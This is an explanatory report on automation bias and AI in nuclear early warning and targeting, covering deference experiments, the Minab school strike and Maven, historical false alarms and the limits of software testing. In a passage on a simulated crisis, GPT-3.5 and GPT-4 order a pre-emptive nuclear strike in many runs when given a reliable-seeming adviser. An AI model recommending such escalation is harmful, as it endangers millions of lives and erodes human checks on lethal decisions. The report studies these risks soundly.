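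In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to identify the aircraft. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3 per cent of rounds, against 18.2 per cent for the civilians. Across all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, the rates of switching to a wrong AI answer were 3.9 and 9.0 per cent.

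The cadets were also better at the task. In practice, they identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly, while the civilians managed 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, and so had good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill alone probably does not explain it.

Both groups appeared to reject correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That figure is probably inflated because, judging by the number of rounds, it seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI and who therefore had nothing to change.

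Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time, against 4.6 per cent). Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin see this as well-calibrated trust, which it often would be outside the laboratory. In the experiment, though, the label did not indicate whether the advice was right. Operators of an early-warning system would also be assured that it had been extensively tested, and they would still remember those assurances when it failed.

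### A simulated nuclear crisis

An undergraduate thesis tested over-trust in a nuclear setting by asking 113 people to make decisions in five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, participants saw 25 early-warning indicators and had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, but the student had manipulated it.

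After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In one group, the AI's assessments were reliable throughout. In another, the AI once gave a clearly unreasonable warning about a low-risk crisis. In the fifth crisis, which was the actual test, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

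| Group | Ordered a strike in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| AI adviser that had been consistently reliable | 31.4% (11 of 35) |
| AI adviser that had failed once | 9.1% (4 of 44) |
| No AI adviser | 8.8% (3 of 34) |

The head counts are calculated from the percentages and the total of 113 participants. The experiment was so small that the effect would have vanished if eight fewer people in the first group had ordered a strike. Even in that group, about two-thirds refused to follow the AI.

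Sixty-eight per cent of participants reported no significant relevant expertise, and the result depends on a single test scenario. No group received the same advice from a human, so the experiment cannot distinguish trust in machines from deference to any adviser with a good record. This matters because the young civilians in Horowitz and Kahn's sample changed their answers almost as often for a human analyst as for an AI.

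Real leaders might be more careful, since they would know that millions of lives depended on their decision. But they might also trust the system more, after seeing it give correct outputs for years instead of four times, and because they could not check the thousands of indicators it analysed.

The group that had seen the AI fail behaved almost exactly like the group without it. This suggests that officers could be trained cheaply by having them experience a convincing failure before they start work. But the fifth crisis tested only participants' responses to a bad recommendation. People who had learned to judge the AI's advice would pass that test, but so would people who had stopped listening to it and would ignore a true warning too.

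The student also ran the exercise with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without an AI adviser, neither model ordered a strike in the fifth crisis. With a consistently reliable adviser, GPT-3.5 ordered one in 90 per cent of runs and GPT-4 in 40 per cent. Both models are several generations old, so these results are no guide to current systems.

### The strike on a school in Minab

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that it helped to identify priority targets and choose weapons. The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. Before the war, an American army corps had used Maven to match, with 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell that needed more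 than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. This saves labour but leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

One of the places hit on the first day was a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths, identified at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible and that the strike was a war crime, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission also rejected the explanation that the attackers were aiming at a neighbouring military site and hit the school by accident, as Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report*. This does not rule out that the attackers aimed at the school believing it was a military building.

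By late November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry into the strike on an Iranian primary school, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Most of what the public knows about them comes from unnamed officials. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) relayed the most detailed account from American media in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). In that account, American intelligence had classified the site as military years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

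According to the same account, some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir, which made the software, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If the account is right, Minab involved an error of omission, in which staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the data were sound.

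Earlier reports put less weight on AI. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that human failings had caused the error and that new technology was unlikely to have done so. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gave a similar account. The earlier and later accounts could both be true, since some people may have left old intelligence in the database and others may have relied on software to catch it. The later reports draw on a longer investigation, but they also depend on officials whose evidence outsiders cannot examine.

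Whether AI caused the strike remains unproven. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), but the Pentagon has not confirmed this. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person may have trusted Maven too much, since humans also approved some of the Patriot launches. It is also not known how long anyone spent reviewing the target, or whether planners would have done better without Maven. They might have consulted the same database and also missed the analyst's note.

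Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI can speed up that kind of error if it merely copies existing military tasks. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The new software may well catch outdated images, but it could also give staff another reason to assume that someone or something has already checked.

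Agahi cites the strike on a school in Minab as a warning about AI in nuclear decisions. The comparison is fair with regard to old data and unchecked assumptions, but the time pressure was different. Evidence that the site had become a school was available for years before the strike, while an officer assessing a missile warning has minutes and may have no other source to consult.

### Over-trust and the degree of automation

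When an AI system assesses that missiles are probably on their way, an early-warning officer can accept the assessment without looking hard at the radar data and pass it on as confirmed. Commanders may then hear that a trained officer has confirmed an attack, without learning that the officer only repeated the software's estimate. If they add their own endorsement, the president receives a single machine output that looks like the agreement of several people.

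This design still gives each person a chance to stop the process. Agahi points out that deciding whether a launch is a real threat requires political and military context that an AI system may lack. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, used such context to dismiss a false satellite warning in 1983, and American crews recognised that a computer's warnings were false in June 1980. Kania doubts that the next officer would be as willing to question the machine. But an officer who does question it, or merely hesitates, prevents a launch, because the design requires somebody to act.

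Patriot in automatic mode fires unless its operators intervene, and a nuclear system whose crew could only veto a launch would do the same. An operator who failed to notice a problem, waited for better information or assumed that a colleague was dealing with it would therefore allow the launch. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action. This attitude favours caution when a launch needs approval, but it favours letting the machine continue when the crew must veto a launch to stop it, especially if the operator fears being the person who blocked retaliation against a real attack.

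A veto also requires skills that its holder rarely uses. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which ice caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft and did not recognise the stall, despite the alarms. Investigators and commentators asked whether years of flying with automation had eroded the pilots' abilities. A nuclear crew would have even less practice, since it might never veto anything outside an exercise.

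Perimeter may both give the General Staff a veto and require approval from the duty officers in the bunker. But the officers learn about two of the three conditions on their checklist, lost communications and nuclear explosions, through instruments. Unless they have another source of information, they cannot check whether the readings are correct. Their approval would then add little protection against a faulty sensor, although an officer could still refuse to launch.

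If a system needs no operator after activation, the risk of over-trust lies with the leaders who switch it on. They must trust in advance that it will recognise a nuclear attack, ignore anything that merely resembles one, and stop when ordered to. A Patriot crew sees the track before it fires, but these leaders would have only test results and the designers' assurances, with no record of how the system behaves in a real nuclear war.

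Over-trust could lead the handful of political and military leaders in charge of the system to activate it in a crisis that did not require it, or to leave it running after damage to sensors and communications had made it less reliable. Nothing would alert them to the mistake as long as the system stayed quiet, and each uneventful day would make it seem safer. Training the missile crews would not help, because the leaders are the ones who most need to understand the system's faults, and they might switch it on only once in their lives.

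## False warnings of nuclear attack and how they were stopped

Early-warning systems have falsely reported nuclear attacks several times. The best-documented cases are American alerts in November 1979 and June 1980, a Soviet one in September 1983 and a Russian one in January 1995. Each time, people dismissed the warning before anyone fired. The information they used is the best available evidence of what an automated launch system would have done in their place.

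### How the United States checked a warning

In 1980 four American command posts received missile warnings. The main one belonged to NORAD, the joint air-defence command of the United States and Canada, and lay inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The others were the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, the Pentagon's command centre, and a reserve centre in Maryland. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, that all the sensors sent their data to NORAD, whose computers analysed it and passed the results to the other three posts. The satellites and the newest coastal radars also sent data directly to those three, so an officer at SAC or the Pentagon could compare NORAD's analysis with data from some of the sensors.

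When a signal was ambiguous, the command posts held a conference call. There were three levels.

| Conference | Who took part | Number held, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference | Duty officers at the command posts | 3,850 |
| Threat assessment conference | Senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack conference | All senior officials, including the president | None |

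There were 1,544 routine low-level conferences in 1979 and 2,159, or about 12 a day, in the first half of 1980. The often-cited figure of 1,500 to 2,000 a year fits 1979 but is too low for 1980. Nearly all the conferences had harmless physical causes. The satellites had to be sensitive enough to detect every missile, so they also picked up other sources of heat, and operators held a conference whenever they moved or reset a sensor in a way that might produce odd readings. Only 78 conferences in 1979, and 69 in the first half of 1980, dealt with a possible threat to North America.

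Computers and communications equipment also sent out false information when no sensor had detected anything. NORAD estimated that this happened two or three times a year. Analysts have since used such counts to estimate the probability of accidental war, but NORAD's figure is a weak basis for such an estimate because nobody recorded these errors before June 1980.

Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a White House memo written that day, records that one of three West Coast radars reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training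 exercise, and the predicted path of one seemed to reach the United States. Faults in the warning system caused the other two conferences.

### November 1979: test data on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a full-scale Soviet attack. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles shown at 1,400, more than 200 of which appeared to come from submarines. The picture was convincing because it came from a simulation of such an attack.

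Press reports blamed the false warning on a training tape loaded by mistake, and many accounts still repeat this. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls it a distortion. Engineers were testing NORAD's new computer system with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data crossed into the live warning display. Smith, in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, an article from an American space unit, adds that the testers ran the test on the operational system instead of the off-line backup it was meant for. But after four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that its investigators could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

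NORAD launched ten fighters, and the airborne command post reserved for the president took off without him. Accounts conflict on whether nuclear forces reacted. Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews went on heightened alert. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Jimmy Carter in a memo that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and no nuclear forces went on higher alert. The memo is probably the better source because it dates from the same month as the incident, though Brown had a reason to play down what happened.

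Officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw within a minute that something was wrong. The satellites and radars were working normally, and the direct lines from them showed no launches. Brown's memo, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), says that a threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that no attack was under way.

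Relations between the superpowers were also fairly calm, which Wright says made officers sceptical from the beginning. The same warning would have been easier to believe the following month, when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The incident worried Soviet leaders too, and Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

Brown assured Carter that the same thing could not happen again, because nobody could now connect a test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Four months later, test data entered the live system twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) reports that on 5 March the computer of a new radar treated a simulated target as real, and that on 6 March an operator in Australia, following a mistaken instruction, set a switch to the wrong position. No forces reacted, because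 under the new rule the command posts were expecting the tests and could recognise the false data. On the second day they also had an open telephone line to one another.

Before the November incident, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of money. Afterwards it got a complete test centre outside the mountain that cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

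### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In late May 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by a different route, so its staff could not see the false numbers they were sending.

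The first sign came on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles and the reserve centre's showed 9,000. The numbers vanished after about six seconds and nobody acted on them, though NORAD began to look for the cause. The next failure, on 3 June, lasted half an hour. The timeline below combines a NORAD summary, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), with Brown's report to Carter in *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980). Times are for Washington and could be a minute out.

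| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine missiles and, seconds later, 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:29 | SAC's screen has cleared; crews shut down the engines but stay on board |
| 2:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
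| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference; soon afterwards a screen shows 220 land-based missiles, all of which have already landed |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
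| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:57 | The conference ends |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert |

The alert therefore went on for 30 minutes after NORAD had first found nothing. In Washington, the president's airborne command post taxied into position for take-off, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser, circulated two days later. Wright (2016) writes in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* that missile launch crews were also told to stand by for orders.

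A false warning probably brought Zbigniew Brzezinski close to waking President Carter. As a former colleague retold the story, an aide telephoned Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, the aide rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dated the call to November 1979, but Wright places it on 3 June 1980, which fits the time of the call much better.

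Officers at the command posts had meanwhile decided within minutes that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and each command post was seeing something different. The last two clues existed only because the chip happened to fail at random. If a fault had sent every command post the same steady, plausible number, only the sensors would have shown that the warning was false.

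On 6 June the error came back. NORAD had returned its computers to the configuration of 3 June in the hope of reproducing the fault, and had installed software that was supposed to catch it. The software did not catch it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the reserve centre's showed 2,020. SAC's crews started their engines again two minutes later. NORAD formally reported no attack after three and a half minutes, and the conference ended half a minute after that, but SAC kept its crews on alert for another 13 minutes. (GAO lists this as a threat assessment conference, but Brown's memo and NORAD's summary both show that it never went above the lowest level.)

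NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. It also stopped using the attack warning format for test messages and installed a screen that showed its staff what they were sending. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's messages with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. The chip remained the official explanation, though NORAD could not make it fail again in later tests. Random twos also do not explain why a screen showed 6 missiles or 9,000. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) found that false reports from other causes "have not stopped".

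### Did the crews save the situation or prolong it?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980. The electronics had produced false information, but people had recognised that it was false, and nobody had done anything irreversible. They considered it prudent to start the bombers' engines, because aircraft on the ground have only minutes to escape an attack and bombers need many more orders before they can strike. Brown also relied on the "human safeguards", although he told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers.

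Pavel Podvig, who has reconstructed the June alerts from declassified documents, draws nearly the opposite lesson. The officers had direct data from satellites and radars showing that there was no attack, but they still gave great weight to a display of random numbers because their checklists specified what to do when the display showed missiles. Podvig sees no good reason for holding a conference at all on 3 June, let alone raising it to a higher level ten minutes later. Hart and Goldwater say that the duty officer raised it to end the incident and make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. But the checklist for the higher-level conference included sending an aircraft into the air, and this was done.

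Podvig's criticism is hardest to answer for 6 June, when SAC's crews ran to their aircraft even though everyone already knew that the system was producing false warnings and NORAD was trying to make it produce another. None of the checklists covered what an officer should do if he did not trust the system. In Podvig's view, the procedures rested on the assumption that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute, which shaped both the checklists and what the officers regarded as sound judgement.

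Under both interpretations, the officers thought the display was wrong almost from the start, rather than trusting it as automation bias would predict. Their disbelief had little effect on what happened next because the procedures included no steps for acting on it. This omission mattered little in June 1980, when the steps on the checklist were reversible and a launch would have needed an order from the president. The same procedures would have been far more dangerous if the last step had been a launch.

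Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the crews could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had confused them first. Procedures that made false warnings easier to dismiss might have made that problem worse.

### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow received a report that the United States had launched a land-based missile. Reports of four more followed within minutes. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer in command.

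The reports came from a satellite in an elongated orbit that took it far above the northern hemisphere. It viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would appear against black space instead of the bright surface of the Earth. This angle normally kept reflected sunlight out of the sensor, but that night the Sun, the satellite and a missile field lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into it. The sensor registered bright points where missile exhaust would appear, and the software classified them as launches. Because all five reports came from one satellite looking at the same clouds, they were no better as evidence than a single report.

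*Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) places the error in a period of high tension, when the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe and NATO was planning an exercise that involved nuclear weapons. Soviet forces had also shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people.

Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. Soviet training taught officers to expect an American attack with hundreds of missiles, and five made little sense as the start of a war. Images from the satellite's telescope did not show a launch. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), Petrov was a software engineer who spent most of his time refining the warning system's algorithms and took regular shifts in the centre only to keep up with it. The system had entered service in late 1982, before it was fully ready. He reported a false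 alarm, although he later said he had thought the odds were about even.

Many accounts add that the ground radars showed nothing. Physics Today points out that the radars would have picked up incoming missiles only some minutes later, so the absence of a detection was at first no evidence either way. It confirmed that the alarm was false only once the missiles should have appeared. Petrov had to make his report before then, and he relied on his knowledge of the warning system and his expectations about how a war would begin.

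Those expectations could have been wrong. Soviet leaders at the time feared a small, sudden strike on Moscow, and an officer who took that fear seriously might have found an attack with five missiles more plausible.

The common claim that Petrov saved the world assumes that the Soviet Union would have launched its missiles if he had confirmed the attack. Podvig disputes this. In his account, the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, did not plan to launch on warning. It built its forces to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived, and Petrov himself never claimed to have prevented a war. General Korobushin, however, described a Soviet system built for launch on warning.

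Even if Korobushin was right, Petrov's confirmation would probably not have been enough to trigger a launch. Korobushin's timetable included a wait for radar confirmation, and on 26 September the radars would have had no missiles to track. It is also unclear how much difference Petrov's report could have made. If the software already sent warnings automatically in 1983, as in the system Ryabikhin describes, Petrov's superiors would have seen the alarm whatever he reported.

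The more realistic danger was that frightened leaders would have received a trained officer's confirmation about ten minutes before radar could show that it was wrong. The leaders might have put their forces on higher alert, and American intelligence might have noticed. Petrov's judgement removed that risk, a considerable achievement even if the legend credits him with more.

### January 1995: a real rocket

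The object that alarmed Russia on 25 January 1995 was a Black Brant XII, a four-stage research rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, its altitude and distance travelled closely resembled those of a Trident II, an American submarine-launched missile. Norway's foreign ministry had announced the launch a month earlier, but for unknown reasons the message never reached the Russian radar crews.

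A single missile was harder to dismiss in this case than five had been in 1983. A nuclear explosion high above Russia could have blinded its radars, so one missile from a submarine made military sense as the first move in a larger attack. The warning reached President Yeltsin, who reported activating his mobile nuclear command system, according to the Arms Control Association.

The alert ended after about eight minutes, when further tracking showed that the rocket was heading out to sea, away from Russia. A second sensor could not have exposed an error, because the radar had correctly detected a rocket. The political situation also made an attack implausible, since the Cold War was over and Russia had no serious dispute with the United States that winter.

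Sources disagree about how dangerous the incident was. A former CIA official called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) questions this, citing several sources, including a former Russian diplomat, who say that officials in Moscow quickly realised the mistake and stood down. The alert on President Yeltsin's briefcase shows that the warning procedure worked as designed, but not that he was considering a launch.

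### What a fixed-rule launcher would have done

If an automatic launcher that followed a fixed rule without human approval had been switched on during each of these incidents, the result would have depended mainly on where the launcher got its information.

| Incident | Rule: fire when the warning system reports an attack | Rule: fire when satellites and radars both report an attack directly | Rule: fire only after nuclear explosions |
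|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Fires | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| June 1980 | Fires, unless it is connected to NORAD's own screens | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| September 1983 | Fires, unless the rule requires more than five missiles | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| January 1995 | May fire before the rocket turns out to be harmless | Probably does not fire | Does not fire |

The second rule works only if the launcher has its own lines to the sensors. The simulation of November 1979 included false messages from both satellites and radars, so a launcher that checked for agreement between them inside NORAD's computer would have found it and fired. On 6 June 1980, three command posts showed an attack within seconds of one another, and a launcher that treated them as independent sources would also have fired. A rule that compared the numbers might have caught the mismatch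 between 2,000, 6 and 2,020, but a programmer would have had to think of that beforehand.

Real missile launches that are not attacks are a harder problem. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched missiles for training, and radar data suggested that one might reach the United States. Satellites and radars can both confirm such a launch without revealing its purpose. In 1995, when Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket, a rule requiring confirmation from both satellites and radar would probably have prevented a launch, because Russia's early-warning satellites were designed mainly to watch missile fields in the United States. But those satellites might also have missed a real attack from a submarine in the Norwegian Sea, and planners who noticed that gap would be tempted to let an automated system launch on radar data alone.

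Raising the number of detected missiles needed to trigger a launch has a similar drawback. A threshold of 100 would have stopped an automated Soviet system from launching in 1983, but it would also have let a small strike on Moscow go unanswered. Petrov could weigh the five reported missiles against the state of the satellite system and everything else he knew that night, without setting a threshold in advance.

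The false warnings might also have coincided with a real launch. Wright notes that the Soviet Union was testing 50 to 60 missiles a year in the early 1980s. If one of those tests had occurred during the 3 June alert, the direct sensor lines would have shown a launch while officers were using them to check the warning. Scott Sagan made the same point about 1979 and 1980, and added that political tension could have made officials more nervous. People, too, might have made the wrong decision under those conditions, so the safe outcomes of these incidents do not prove that human judgement is a dependable safeguard.

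None of the four incidents would have triggered Perimeter, because there were no nuclear explosions for it to detect. Only the Norwegian rocket incident of January 1995 happened after the system entered service, and there is no evidence that anyone had switched it on then. Its designers had avoided the most common source of false alarms by making it ignore missile warnings. As a result, it could act only after warheads had landed, which was too late to save any missiles from the attack.

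This protection depends on how the launcher receives information about the explosions. Perimeter was supposed to detect them with its own sensors. At the height of the alert on 3 June 1980, an American screen falsely showed that 220 missiles had already landed. A launcher that received impact reports through the same link would have counted those impacts as real.

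## Why testing cannot rule out software and AI faults

Engineers dealt with the faults behind the false warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983 only after the faults appeared in live systems. Tests catch many faults before a system enters service, but some kinds are far harder to catch than others. Tests of an automated nuclear launch system would also have to rule out errors that might occur only once in thousands of years.

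### Four kinds of fault

Hardware failures are the easiest faults to plan for. A part that passed its tests can fail later by wearing out or coming loose, as the NORAD chip did in 1980. Engineers can test such parts in large numbers, estimate how often they fail, and install spares.

A coding error makes a program do something its designers did not intend. In February 1991, a Patriot battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The software counted time in tenths of a second, a fraction that binary numbers cannot represent exactly, so the clock drifted. After 100 hours of continuous running, it was off by a third of a second, and the radar searched for the Scud more than half a kilometre from its true position. A longer test would have exposed the error, but the Army had not expected crews to leave the system on for so long.

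A program can also meet its specification, the description of what it should do, and still do the wrong thing because the specification is wrong. In October 1960, a new American warning radar in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack when its signals bounced off the rising Moon. The equipment worked, but its designers had not allowed for such echoes. Tests often miss this kind of fault because testers check the program against the same specification. Mathematical proof can establish that code meets a specification, but it cannot establish that the specification fits the conditions the system will face.

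Finally, parts that each work as intended can interact in a way nobody foresaw. On 28 October 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, operators of a radar in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a real satellite came over the horizon, and the office that normally told them about passing satellites had other work during the crisis. Nobody can test every such combination. The 200 or so programmes in the American nuclear command network form nearly 20,000 pairs and 1.3 million groups of three.

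### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX airliner's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

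On 29 October 2018 that sensor gave a reading about 21 degrees too high on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots raised it, and a few seconds later the software pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 a false reading from one sensor led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which killed 157.

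MCAS had followed its specification in both accidents. The specification was based on the assumptions that one sensor was enough and that pilots would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds. Boeing kept the second assumption even though, according to a 2020 report by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator test, with a result the company classed as catastrophic.

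Boeing intended every 737 MAX to have a working warning light to alert pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but a software error made the light work only on aircraft with an optional display, about a fifth of the fleet.

The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor, switched off the motor that moved the tail, and landed safely. A launch system with no operator would have nobody to switch off a malfunctioning part. Boeing's corrected software compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree, much as a launch rule can require satellites and radar to agree.

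### How much testing would be enough

Suppose a state wants to be 95 per cent confident that its launch system would fire wrongly less than once in 10,000 years of operation. If the true rate were exactly once in 10,000 years, the chance of seeing no wrongful launch in *T* years of testing would be e^(−*T*/10,000), which falls to 5 per cent when *T* is about 30,000. Engineers would therefore need about 30,000 years of testing without a wrongful launch. They could run 1,000 copies side by side for 30 years, but a significant change to the software would restart the count.

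Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in 1993 that it would take impractically long to show by testing that flight-control software is reliable enough. Testers can at least reproduce the conditions in which aircraft fly. Nobody knows what data a launch system would receive in a nuclear war, so even 30,000 years of tests might cover the wrong conditions.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

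The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents result from the structure of a system more than from anyone's carelessness. He singled out systems that are both complex, so small failures combine in ways their operators cannot see or understand in time, and tightly coupled, so one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light suggested it had closed. The operators misread the situation and reduced the cooling water the reactor needed.

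Scott Sagan applied this theory to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose them as a hard test of Perrow's theory because they had never had an accidental nuclear explosion or an unauthorised launch. But he found many close calls, including the one at the New Jersey radar. He also found that military organisations often explained mishaps in ways that protected their reputations, which made the mishaps harder to learn from.

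The opposing school studies "high-reliability organisations". In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, of the University of California, Berkeley, observed aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company that ran a nuclear plant. These organisations operated dangerous, complex technology with very few serious accidents. Their leaders prioritised safety, their staff trained constantly, and on a carrier even a junior sailor could stop a landing. La Porte later objected that Sagan had exaggerated the disagreement. He said the Berkeley group had described how some organisations achieve a good record and had never promised that accidents could not happen.

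Sagan's close calls are also ambiguous evidence, since they show both that faults kept occurring and that something stopped each one. The Berkeley research, though, gives little reason to trust an automated launcher. Carrier crews handle aircraft every day and learn from small errors, whereas a launch system never performs its real task until it is needed. Automation would also remove many of the people whose alertness made those organisations reliable.

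### Safeguards that create new faults

Each added safeguard is another part that can fail or interact with the rest of the system. For example, in June 1980, messages that NORAD sent to test its communication lines carried false missile counts.

Sagan describes a false alarm on 25 October 1962. A guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the alarm for launching fighters instead. Pilots of nuclear-armed jets believed war had begun and were heading for take-off when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

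Another safeguard both prevented a mistake and created a danger. From 1961 the US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling near Thule, the Greenland base with the warning radar, so that if communications failed, its crew could report whether the base still existed. That November, Strategic Air Command lost contact with Thule and NORAD at the same time and ordered bomber crews to prepare for take-off. The crew near Thule reported that the base was intact. A motor had overheated at a relay station in Colorado, and all the lines ran through that station, although planners had believed they were independent.

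In January 1968 a B-52 whose crew was assigned to check on the Thule radar if it went silent caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. None produced a nuclear explosion. Sagan points out that if the aircraft had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, commanders would have lost both the radar and the aircraft, just as they would have in a Soviet attack.

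### When silence counts as evidence of attack

Most safety devices stop a machine when a signal is lost. A train, for example, brakes if its driver lets go of the handle. A system like Perimeter instead treats a lost signal as a reason to proceed. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that, after a nuclear explosion, Perimeter treated the loss of its communications link as meaning that the leaders were dead. It had no way to observe the leaders directly, so it could not distinguish a broken cable from a destroyed command post.

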